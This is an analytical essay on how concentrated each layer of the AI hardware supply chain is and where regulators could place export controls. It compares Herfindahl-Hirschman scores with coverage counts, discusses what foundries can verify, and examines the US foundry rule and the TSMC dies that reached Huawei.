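# Industry concentration in the AI hardware supply chain and where to place controls

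## Why would a regulator care how many firms make AI hardware?

The AI hardware supply chain is the series of industries that turn silicon, chemicals and machine tools into the computing power companies use to train and run AI models. Its central product is the accelerator, a chip built for AI calculation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Each stage, or layer, has its own set of firms. One company sells the most advanced lithography machines, while hundreds of operators rent out the resulting computing power.

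Governments that want to limit who gets advanced AI, or to learn what people do with it, have to choose which of these firms to place under an enforceable legal duty. Supervising three firms is very different from supervising three hundred, so the number of firms at each layer matters to a regulator for practical reasons, apart from the usual antitrust concern about prices.

### From lithography machine to rented cluster

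The AI hardware supply chain runs from machines and materials upstream to the people who use the computing downstream. The finest patterns on an Nvidia data-center GPU, for example, are printed with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of EUV machines. Chipmakers also need other equipment. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, using industry data from about 2021, lists Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States as the main makers of several tools that deposit and etch layers of material. Two Japanese firms, Tokyo Electron and Screen, made nearly all the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive resist.

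Nvidia designs chips but owns no chip factory. Its engineers draw the circuit in electronic design automation software, which comes mostly from American vendors such as Synopsys and Cadence. A designer can also license ready-made circuit blocks from firms such as Britain's Arm. Grunewald and Phenicie write in *How AI Chips Are Made* that designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer. The designer works from a kit of specifications for one manufacturing process and sends the factory files that fix the chip's physical layout.

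A foundry is a company that manufactures chips designed by others. One foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, makes nearly all the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that tracks AI hardware. TSMC's machines deposit, pattern and etch material on a silicon wafer over hundreds of steps to produce finished processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. TSMC joins the memory and processor in a step called advanced packaging.

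The result must still be built into a computer. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble and test its final products. Switches and cables from Nvidia, Broadcom, Arista or Cisco then link thousands of accelerators so they can work on one job. Finally, a cloud operator houses the machines in a data center and rents them out. The largest operators, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers, and newer, smaller companies that mainly rent out accelerators, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds.

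Several of these firms operate in more than one layer. TSMC both fabricates and packages chips, Samsung runs a foundry and makes memory, and Google and Amazon design custom accelerators for their own clouds. Marciniak (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that such vertical links let a company with its own cloud reserve scarce processors for itself and sell computing to its competitors. The overlap partly helps a regulator, since one license on TSMC covers two layers, but it also means that adding up firms layer by layer overstates how many there are.

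### The argument from concentration

Concentration matters to a government with a small staff because a duty on a few hardware suppliers reaches all their customers, including ones the government has never heard of. The most capable models need more specialized chips than a developer can put together at short notice; Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts a frontier training run at 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 fabrication plants that an inspector would have to watch to follow the supply of AI chips.

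The US government needed little paperwork to restrict sales of an Nvidia chip to China. In April 2025 it told the company that its H20 chip, a model for the Chinese market, now needed an export license. Officials did not have to find or visit the Chinese buyers. Demand for the chip fell, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for surplus stock and purchase commitments.

A duty imposed on chip factories comes too late for chips that have already shipped. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. Barnett judges it much easier to track new production than to find chips already in circulation, and a factory duty becomes more useful only as new chips replace old ones.

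The argument in this form goes back to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which claims that computing power, or "compute", has four properties. It is detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and a building that uses that much power is hard to hide. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Finally, its supply chain is highly concentrated. Most of these properties are weaker in data, algorithms and trained models, since anyone who has a copy can make another. The paper cites as a precedent the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

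The claims are not equally solid. Sastry and colleagues concede that finding a data center does not reveal which models run inside it; for that, the operator has to keep records and hand them over. Concentration is a weaker basis for regulation because the number of companies able to make chips can change from decade to decade, while chips will always be physical objects that use electricity. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, bases the case on detectability, excludability and quantifiability alone, and treats concentration as a temporary opportunity that is already shrinking. The industry is still highly concentrated for now, and Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds that concentration rises steeply from the cloud towards the physical inputs.

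### Four things to ask of a firm

Having few firms helps a regulator only if those firms can do what the regulator wants. The least demanding request is to refuse supply, which requires that the supplier know who the buyer is and that the buyer have no other source. ASML meets both conditions without any knowledge of AI. Akimitsu adds that such power lies upstream, where an input makes up so little of the final product's cost that a higher price would hardly matter, but losing the input would stop production.

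A regulator might instead mandate a governance feature, a function in the chip or its firmware that helps enforce or verify a rule, for instance by confirming the chip's location. This requires control over the chip's design, which Nvidia has but ASML lacks, because ASML's machines print any circuit a customer brings. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but firmware can access them, and Ansari rates them the weakest option against a determined owner. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to reach enough chips, which puts wide coverage in 2032 at the earliest.

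Customer checks depend on a continuing relationship with the final user. A cloud operator has one, since it knows who pays and can end the service partway through a job. A chip designer that sells through server builders may never learn who the final user is. Cloud operators' checks are vulnerable if the operators don't coordinate, because a customer turned away by one can split the work among several others.

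Reporting requires good records but no control over anyone. Cloud operators already log chip-hours, electricity and network use for billing. The United States tried this in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which asked developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and operators to report very large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari counts the order as proof that such reporting is administratively workable, though neither the US, the EU nor Britain has built an independent way to check the figures companies submit.

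One license can combine several of these demands. US terms for chip sales to China in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. They also call for an assurance that the sales will not divert foundry capacity from American customers, and they require the buyer to screen its remote users. A data center in China must do this screening, and American inspectors have little access there, so the practical sanction is to stop the exporter's next shipment.

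Most of the controls now in force work through export licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, classifies chips by performance, and a company needs a license to send a listed chip to a restricted destination or customer. BIS can attach conditions to that license. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad can also fall under US control if its production relied on American technology, software or equipment, and practically every advanced plant uses American tools. Foreign foundries therefore need a BIS license to send chips to certain blacklisted Chinese developers, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes guidance of May 31, 2026, that requires a license for sales to a Chinese company's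 foreign subsidiary, wherever the subsidiary operates. Since November 19, 2026, a further rule has covered chips bound for any data center that provides significant computing to such companies. BIS (2026) says this rule is meant to keep buyers from getting around the shipping rules "through remote computing arrangements". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule applies to American items even inside a foreign-made product, however small their share of it.

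### Does efficiency make the hardware irrelevant?

All of this assumes that hardware will stay important, but there is a serious argument that it will matter less each year, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. Barnett collects estimates of the yearly saving that range from 3-fold to 60-fold, which is wide enough to make planning difficult. If nothing else changed, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 100 after a little over six years at the low rate, and after about 20 months at the high one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year. Rules for one foundry and three memory makers would do little to control a model that runs on a gaming PC.

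The reply is that the best models keep improving too. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates the effect of training compute from that of better methods in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. Better methods mattered more at lower levels of performance. The compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and close to 8,000-fold when small developers were included. The findings therefore lend support to both sides of the dispute. The paper does not cover later models, so it cannot settle how far newer training methods have shifted the balance.

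Two further findings support the reply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from scale, because some improvements reach their full effect only in large training runs. A developer with a small cluster would then gain less from published advances than the headline rates suggest. The leading companies also evidently think they still need hardware, even though they have some of the best algorithms in the world. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023.

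I would not be enough, though, to show that the largest systems need the most compute if the danger lay elsewhere.

A regulator can still find the most powerful AI system at any given time by tracking chips. Tracking becomes less useful for controlling a fixed capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, because that capability gets cheaper to develop every year. Use is also harder to govern than training because, as Barnett notes, a model trained on tens of thousands of GPUs can then run on just a few.

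### What a short list of firms costs

Even where hardware matters, a low firm count has drawbacks, and evasion is the most visible. A rule that makes chips scarce for some buyers makes smuggling profitable. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 supplied roughly a third of the country's computing power.

Foreign substitution works more slowly. A country that cannot buy from the regulated firms has a strong reason to develop its own suppliers, and the rule does not cover the chips they sell. Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which come from a separate manufacturing chain because US controls restricted the company's access to TSMC, made up about 6% of AI chips in 2025. How much of this the controls caused is open to dispute. Sastry and colleagues cite the view that China was working towards chip independence well before the US restrictions of October 2022.

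Regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered toward the interests of the firms it is meant to govern, is the hardest harm of concentration to measure. A regulator that supervises only a few firms depends on them for technical knowledge, and those firms have a lot of money at stake in each decision. The government can also gain a financial interest in the sales it regulates. When the United States licensed some H20 sales to China in August 2025, officials told NVIDIA that they expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue, which would mean it earned more by granting more licenses.

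## How should concentration be measured for control?

The number of companies in a layer is a poor guide to how hard it would be to regulate, because a start-up counts as much as Nvidia. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) identifies 1,246 companies producing AI goods or services in 32 economies, across five layers from computing hardware to applications. A regulator would not want to license all of them, so it needs to know each firm's share of supply and decide how much the small ones matter. The usual measure of concentration, which comes from antitrust practice, gives small firms almost no weight.

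### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared market shares. For n firms with percentage shares s₁ to sₙ:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly has an HHI of 100², or 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms has an HHI of 100. The score is hard to interpret on its own, so economists often use its reciprocal. Akimitsu explains that dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. A market with an HHI of 2,500 is therefore as concentrated as one with four equal firms.

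The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which corresponds to between five and six equal-sized firms. They presume a merger between competitors is illegal if it both leaves the market above that threshold and raises the index by more than a set amount. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500 and required a rise of more than 200, and the 2023 guidelines lowered both figures (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The FTC announced in February 2025 that it would keep the 2023 version. *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) quotes an FTC lawyer about the guidelines' usefulness for AI mergers.

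The threshold for "highly concentrated" is a convention for deciding which mergers deserve suspicion. Chip design software scores 2,030, which is below the threshold in the 2010 guidelines but above the current one.

### Measuring the layers on one scale

Akimitsu's finding that concentration rises towards the physical inputs is based on this index. Analysts usually describe each layer in its own units, which makes layers hard to compare, so Akimitsu gathered market shares from trade trackers, industry bodies and official statistics and calculated an HHI for as many layers as possible. Akimitsu labels each figure by how directly it was observed. The best grade, "measured", is for a primary count or official statistic, and the weakest, "proxy", is for a substitute with a known gap. The hardware figures describe 2025 markets, using data available in July 2026.

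| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Anyone can recompute these scores by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. Three companies hold the entire memory market, so if the largest has 57 percent, the other two share 43 percent. If they split it 22 and 21, the score is 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174. In packaging, TSMC's 90 percent share contributes 8,100, and the remaining 10 percent of the market adds at most 100.

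Where a source lumps small suppliers together, Akimitsu counts them in the market total but leaves out their squared shares, as if they were countless tiny firms. The other 10 percent of packaging therefore adds nothing to the index. This makes the published score a lower bound, but the error is small. If a single rival held that 10 percent, the index would rise only from 8,100 to 8,200.

The cloud score works the same way. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives Amazon 29 percent, Microsoft 20 and Google 13 in the third quarter of 2025, and the squares of these shares add up to 1,410. That sum leaves out more than a third of the market. The fourth-placed firm, Alibaba, was only a little over a quarter of Google's size, so none of the omitted firms had much more than 3 percent, and including them all could not raise the score much above 1,550. An antitrust lawyer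 can safely ignore these smaller firms, but a regulator trying to keep computing power from a particular customer has to account for them, because the customer could rent from one of them instead.

### Why an antitrust measure can mislead

Antitrust agencies want to know whether sellers can raise prices or otherwise exploit their customers. Squaring the shares suits that purpose because it gives large firms much more weight, and very small rivals usually can't expand fast enough to hold down a large firm's price. A firm with half the market adds 2,500 points to the index, while a firm with a tenth adds 100. Even for this purpose, the index is only a first look, since concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, as the economist Carl Shapiro warns in a passage cited by Akimitsu.

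How well a control works depends on which sellers it leaves out, because a barred buyer needs only one willing seller. That seller may well be a small firm that no inspector has visited. A firm with 1 percent of a market adds only one point to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which runs to 10,000, but leaving that firm out of a rule leaves 1 percent of supply uncovered. A market can have dozens of such firms and still score the same as a market with three or four firms of equal size.

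The two purposes also call for different market boundaries. In merger cases, antitrust agencies commonly ask whether customers would switch to something else if the price rose slightly, often by 5 percent. A buyer who has been refused will accept much worse substitutes, such as older chips, slower chips or rented ones at twice the price. The market that matters for control is therefore often wider than the antitrust market, and the leading firm's share of it is smaller.

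High concentration is a problem for an antitrust agency but makes an export-control office's job easier. If two of the three memory makers merged, their customers would have reason to complain, and the export-control office would have one fewer license to supervise.

### The coverage count

A more direct measure is the coverage count, the smallest number of firms whose combined share reaches a chosen target. Sort the firms so that s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₙ, and let T be the percentage of supply the regulator wants to cover. The coverage count is then

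k(T) = the smallest k for which s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ ≥ T

Subtracting the sum from 100 gives the leakage from firms the rule doesn't bind. Goods diverted from the bound firms add to that leakage.

Two markets with nearly the same HHI can require very different amounts of work from a regulator. In hypothetical Market A, four firms have shares of 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent, so the HHI is 1,600 + 400 + 400 + 400 = 2,800. In hypothetical Market B, one firm has 52 percent and 48 firms have 1 percent each, so the HHI is 2,704 + 48 = 2,752. An antitrust agency would consider the two markets almost equally concentrated, each equivalent to a market of about three and a half equal firms. But a regulator that had to cover every firm would oversee four in Market A and 49 in Market B.

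| Share of supply to cover | Firms to bind in Market A | Firms to bind in Market B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 3 | 29 |
| 95% | 4 | 44 |
| 100% | 4 | 49 |

Market B is the easier of the two to regulate if covering half the supply is enough, but by far the harder if the target is 95 percent. The ranking of two layers can therefore reverse when the target changes, and no single index can capture that.

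The HHI gives some information about coverage, mostly near the top of its range. The largest firm's percentage share is at least the HHI divided by 100 and at most the square root of the HHI. At an HHI of 8,100, the largest firm must hold between 81 and 90 percent, so a control that binds it alone covers most of the market. At 2,800, the largest firm could hold anywhere from 28 to 53 percent, a range so wide that the index is nearly useless for planning.

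The coverage target should depend on how much harm the uncovered supply could do. Epoch AI counts about 20 million AI chips, so 95 percent coverage would leave out about a million, ten times the number Barnett gives for a very large frontier training run. That coverage would still make a large run difficult if the remaining chips were weak or scattered among many owners. A regulator worried about smaller models would need a higher target, or a different kind of rule.

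### Shares of what, held by whom?

Both measures depend on the shares that go into them, and published shares are mostly shares of revenue. Suppose one designer sells a chip for $30,000, while a cloud company builds an equally fast chip for its own use and books it at a cost of $10,000. If they make the same number, the designer has 75 percent of the spending but only half of the computing power. Operations per second, or at least a physical quantity, is a better unit for control. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes one effort to measure physical quantities, which estimates how much of the world's advanced logic, memory and packaging capacity the leading AI chip designers use.

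Shares of new sales also differ from shares of installed chips. If the installed stock doubles every year and nobody retires a chip, chips sold after a rule takes effect make up half of the stock after one year, three-quarters after two and 94 percent after four. A rule that binds suppliers of 90 percent of new chips would therefore cover 45 percent of the stock after its first year. Coverage measured at factories is a forecast of what the regulator will eventually reach, whereas coverage measured at cloud operators can describe what it reaches now, because they already have the machines.

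Corporate ownership also changes the number of duties needed. If one parent company owned 20 of the 48 small firms in Market B and could answer for all of them, 95 percent coverage would take 25 duties instead of 44. This works only where the parent controls its subsidiaries, because a minority shareholder can't promise compliance on a company's behalf.

The coverage count also assumes that the regulator can bind any firm. If one of the firms with 20 percent of Market A is beyond the legal reach of the regulator and its allies, coverage can't exceed 80 percent, and the regulator can't meet a 95 percent target however many licenses it issues. Akimitsu argues that antitrust can't touch the most concentrated layers because they are under foreign or state control. Export control reaches further than merger review, but even when the count is one firm, controlling that firm may require the consent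 of two governments, as it does when the United States wants to restrict a Dutch monopolist.

The last adjustment is for how long rivals would need to catch up. A 90 percent share is of little use to a regulator if rivals can copy the product within a year, but very useful if they need ten. The rule itself can help rivals catch up faster. If only the large firm in Market B had to meet a burdensome requirement and a quarter of its customers moved to unregulated competitors, coverage would fall from 52 to 39 percent without anyone breaking the law. A coverage count taken before a rule exists therefore tends to overstate the coverage the rule will achieve, especially where small suppliers can expand quickly.

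### Does concentration still rise upstream?

The cloud figure is the weakest in Akimitsu's series. It measures all cloud infrastructure revenue, including ordinary business computing, so Akimitsu labels it a proxy. It also leaves out companies such as Meta that run large AI clusters for their own products and sell no cloud services.

Even for general cloud revenue, whether the cloud falls below the merger line depends on whose figures one uses. Synergy Research Group gave the top three firms 63 percent of the market. For the same quarter, ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending hit $102.6 billion in Q3 2025* (2025) reports that another analyst firm, Omdia, gave them 66 percent and Amazon alone 32, which implies an HHI of at least 1,600. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, put the three firms at nearly three-quarters of the market and call the cloud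 "similarly concentrated" to AI chips, where they give Nvidia over 90 percent. If three firms hold 74 percent between them, the HHI is at least 1,825 however they divide it, which is above the line.

More recent figures move the other way. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gives shares of 28, 20 and 15 percent, which produce an HHI of 1,409, practically the same as before. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in the year to the third quarter of 2026 Amazon lost three points and Google gained three, which would bring the index to about 1,300. Anthropic and SpaceX also entered the ten largest providers for the first time. New suppliers like these barely change the HHI, but a regulator would add them to its list immediately.

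The cloud is still less concentrated than the layers above. It could match memory's score of 4,174 only if its largest operator held at least 42 percent of the market, and none of these trackers puts Amazon's share above a third. Shares of AI compute could differ from shares of revenue, but they would have to be very unequal to reverse the ranking.

A second weakness is that Akimitsu measures some layers by firm and others by country, a choice that can change the result tenfold. For developers of frontier AI models, the index was around 490 in 2025 when calculated by organization, but about 5,539 in 2026 when calculated by nationality, because most of the developers are American or Chinese. The mineral scores at the far upstream end, such as gallium's 9,804, are all national, so they don't show whether a country that refines nearly all of a metal has one refiner or thirty. Likewise, Taiwan's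 92 percent share of leading-edge chip fabrication doesn't show how many companies a rule would have to bind there. National shares are still useful for working out which governments must cooperate.

Several shares are also old or loosely sourced. Akimitsu's text cites a 2021 report for the statement that one firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, while the note under the table cites analyst estimates. The market has changed too much since 2021 for that report to establish the current share. The packaging score has a different problem because it measures TSMC's share of CoWoS packaging, and CoWoS is TSMC's own name for its process. Defining a market by one company's process tends to inflate that company's share, so the 90 percent may overstate TSMC's share of all the packaging that could serve an AI chip.

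The broad contrast remains when the comparison is limited to the five layers scored by firm, which excludes the national figures and most of the doubtful ones. It also holds when the coverage count is used instead. Reaching 95 percent of general cloud revenue would take at least a dozen firms, and probably many more, since Synergy Research Group describes an "extremely long tail" of small providers. Design software would take more than three firms, while memory takes three, packaging at least two, and EUV lithography one.

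Concentration does not rise steadily as one moves upstream. Memory is an input to packaging, but its HHI is about half as high. Akimitsu gives no HHI for silicon wafers or for chipmaking equipment as a whole, but five firms make up 90 percent of the wafer industry and 70 percent of the equipment industry. By that measure, equipment looks little more concentrated than the cloud, where three firms have 63 percent. Copper mining, near the start of the chain, has an HHI of only 1,206 even when measured by country.

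The equipment figure is low because it combines machines that can't replace one another. Having several suppliers of etching tools doesn't help a factory that loses its lithography supplier, and the combined figure hides ASML's monopoly. Distance upstream is therefore a rough guide to where a few firms could enforce a rule. A regulator would do better to identify the steps that no chipmaker can skip and count the suppliers for each.

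## Can a few foundries enforce rules on AI chips?

Every AI accelerator has to be made in an advanced chip factory, and TSMC runs most of them. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip production at 92 percent. TSMC is the only Taiwanese company producing at the leading edge, so this is effectively TSMC's share. Samsung, Intel and others make the remaining 8 percent, and their individual shares depend on whether the count includes processors that Samsung and Intel make for their own products. TSMC is at least as dominant in AI accelerators, making nearly all of them.

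A regulator could cover 90 percent of leading-edge production by binding TSMC alone. Adding Samsung and Intel would bring in practically all the leading-edge capacity in allied jurisdictions. The three companies would still account for just under 95 percent of AI chips, because Huawei's accelerators made up about 6 percent of the total in 2025 and in principle come from Chinese factories, chiefly SMIC's. A rule that covered older processes would also have to bind more companies. US rules start at the 16/14-nanometer generation, which is about a decade old, and GlobalFoundries and Taiwan's UMC also make chips of that generation.

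### Packaging as a second gate

TSMC also does about 90 percent of the packaging that joins finished processor dies to memory, if one counts only its own CoWoS process. The alternatives include Intel and Samsung, which both make and package chips, and independent outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), such as Taiwan's ASE and the American firm Amkor. TSMC alone is also enough to meet a 90 percent target for packaging, but a higher target would require including other packagers.

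Packaging needs separate attention because it determines how powerful the finished product is. A designer can order modest dies, which attract little notice at the foundry, and then have a packager combine several of them with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Only the packager sees how powerful the whole product is. When TSMC does both jobs, it sees this too, but a customer may prefer to have its dies packaged elsewhere.

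### What a foundry can and cannot see

An order starts with a customer account, which gives the foundry a company name, an address and a contract. The customer then sends a layout file containing the shapes to print on each layer of the chip. The foundry's software checks that the shapes obey the rules of the manufacturing process, such as the minimum distance between wires. The foundry turns the file into photomasks, the stencils that its lithography machines use, and makes as many wafers as the customer orders. It may test the dies before shipping them to the customer's chosen packager.

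A foundry learns a lot about a chip by making it, without having to ask the customer. It knows the process generation and the die size, and it can estimate the number of transistors from the layout. It also knows how many wafers it has made, which limits the number of chips. For example, about 80 dies of 650 square millimeters fit on a standard 300-millimeter wafer, so 10,000 wafers can produce at most about 800,000 chips.

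The foundry has a much harder time telling what the chip can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the text of the US foundry rule, explains that a contract can bar a foundry from analyzing a customer's confidential design file. Even with permission, the foundry may struggle to work out the chip's performance from that file, because the designer keeps the higher-level description of the circuit and may not have finished the firmware when production starts.

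Several companies separate a foundry from the final user of its chips, and even the foundry's own customer may be a front for someone else.

### Which duties fit

Refusing orders is the duty that suits a foundry best. A foundry that has reason to doubt a customer can refuse the order without any agreement about how the chip works, and the refusal takes effect before the chip is made. Reporting volumes is nearly as easy, since foundries already count wafers for billing.

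A foundry could also check that a chip contains a required circuit, but this kind of check is more limited. If a regulator wanted every accelerator to contain a block that meters its use, the foundry could compare each layout with a reference copy of the block. Ansari describes a proposal in which each security block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion, so a single block would be about one two-millionth of the chip's transistors. Pattern-matching software can find something that small if the designer has copied it unchanged. Showing that the block controls anything is harder. A block with its crucial wires missing could pass a simple comparison, so the foundry would have to trace the block's connections, with the designer's help.

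A foundry could also give each chip an identity. Photomasks print the same pattern on every die, so a unique number or key has to be added later, typically when test equipment blows tiny fuses on the die. The foundry could keep a register linking each number to a wafer, a date and a customer. An inspector who found the chip in a data center could then trace it to the original order. If the foundry ships its wafers untested, the packager would have to do this job.

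None of these duties lets a foundry guarantee that a governance feature stays on. Many functions of a modern accelerator depend on firmware, which the designer signs with a private key and can replace after the sale. The foundry doesn't have the key and has no connection to the chip once it has shipped. A firmware update could turn off a location check on every chip of a given model without changing the hardware.

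Hard-wiring the feature would let a foundry inspect far more of it than if it relied on firmware. In the proposal that Ansari describes, thousands of small blocks each check a license against a public key fixed in read-only memory, and each can disable some of the chip's essential logic. But whoever holds the matching private key still decides which chips get a license, and Ansari notes that the blocks have no single tamper-proof boundary around them. The foundry can certify the chip only as it left the factory, so the regulator needs the designer or the operator to confirm its condition a year later.

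### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

TSMC failed the most important test so far of whether a foundry knows where its chips will end up. In 2023 and 2024 it made processor dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. The Reuters reporter Alper recounts that the dies later turned up inside AI processors sold by Huawei, which is under heavy US sanctions. In an August 2026 letter, the House Select Committee on China calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei and says there were "millions" of dies. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* identifies the Huawei processor as the Ascend 910B.

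Two million is the smallest number of dies that fits the committee's description. Assuming each die measured 650 square millimeters, the order would have taken at least 25,000 wafers. Even if every accelerator used two dies, two million dies would be enough for a million accelerators, ten times Barnett's upper figure for a frontier training run. However, Ascends are weaker than Nvidia's best chips, and Huawei would also have needed the memory. TSMC had to know how many dies it was making and which company had ordered them, but it apparently didn't know they were for Huawei.

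The case also makes it harder to estimate how much production is outside TSMC's control. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, argued in a letter that Huawei's flagship chip seemed to come from Taiwan and South Korea, not China (summarized in *Moolenaar*, 2025). Some of the 6 percent of AI chips attributed to Huawei in 2025 may therefore contain dies that TSMC would have refused to make if it had been better informed.

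A regulator that binds one foundry has only one firm to oversee, but that foundry still has hundreds of customers to check. Concentration also makes a mistake more serious, because a company that has deceived TSMC once can order as much as TSMC will make. I don't think this is an argument for having more foundries, since a front company could then try each of them until one accepted the order. But even if rules on one foundry cover the market, they may not keep chips from prohibited buyers unless the foundry knows who its customers are.

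### How the January 2025 rule works

The US responded by making foundries rely less on what their customers told them. Guidance from October 2023 had told foundries to investigate any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security later concluded that chips below that threshold could also exceed the legal performance limit. A designer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packager build it into a product that needed a license.

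The new rule, which foundries had to follow from January 31, 2025, reverses the burden of proof. It covers logic chips that are made at the 16/14-nanometer level or below, or that have non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat. A foundry or packager must presume that such a chip is a controlled accelerator for data centers and meet every license requirement for one, unless it can rebut the presumption. There are three ways to do so, and in November 2026 BIS closed two of them to designers from certain countries.

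| Basis for rebutting the presumption | Condition | Open to unapproved designers from the restricted countries since November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's status | BIS has approved the designer, or it qualifies as "authorized" | Only if they gain that status |
| The foundry's count | The foundry packaged the chip outside China and other arms-embargoed countries and attests that it is below the transistor limit | No |
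| An approved packager's count | A packager on the US list attests that the finished chip is below the limit | No |

The limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole packaged chip, well under half the number on an H100. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS chose to measure process generation and transistor count because the foundry can check both. It knows the process generation directly and can establish the transistor count with the packager.

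The original list of approved designers has 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Boeing and Honeywell. An "authorized" designer has not been vetted as these companies were. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in one of two groups of US partners, have no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country, and give the foundry information about itself. The foundry sends this information to BIS in quarterly reports, along with the products and quantities sold. The vetting form includes questions about whether a freight company is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

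The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the reporting duty to foundries explicitly because there are so few of them and they can help check the much larger number of designers and packagers they work with. This depends on foundries getting honest answers, and BIS plainly had doubts about relying on authorized designers indefinitely. It originally planned that, from April 13, 2026, only companies that had applied for full approval would have authorized status, which would end 180 days after they applied. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April date to December 31, 2026, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to add 20 approved designers.

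The separate list of 24 packagers includes TSMC, Samsung, Intel, ASE and Amkor, but also firms such as Doosan Tesna and Ardentec, whose main business is testing. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) objects that only the company doing the packaging, not a firm providing only test services, can verify the transistor count. It adds that when the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry needs the packager's attestation before it ships the wafer, so the packager has to vouch for a product it hasn't yet seen, based on a plan.

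Under the rule, TSMC could not have shipped bare dies on Sophgo's assurance alone. A company headquartered in China can be neither approved nor authorized, so TSMC would have needed a transistor count from its own packaging operation or from a listed packager. A front company in Taiwan with well-hidden owners would have had a better chance of evading the rule, at least until somebody looked into its ownership.

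### Doubtful enforcement, and the November 2026 changes

In May 2025 BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate regulation that would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. Tom's Hardware reports this as a decision not to enforce the foundry rule itself. Alper says only that the foundry rule's enforcement became uncertain because the rule referred to the abandoned regulation. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China complained that it was unclear whether TSMC might again ship unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks.

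BIS extended the foundry rule's deadline for designers in April 2026, so it must have considered the rule still in effect. But a foundry deciding whether to turn away a paying customer needs more certainty. Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reports that two senators, one from each party, asked in June for tighter rules to stop foundries making advanced AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

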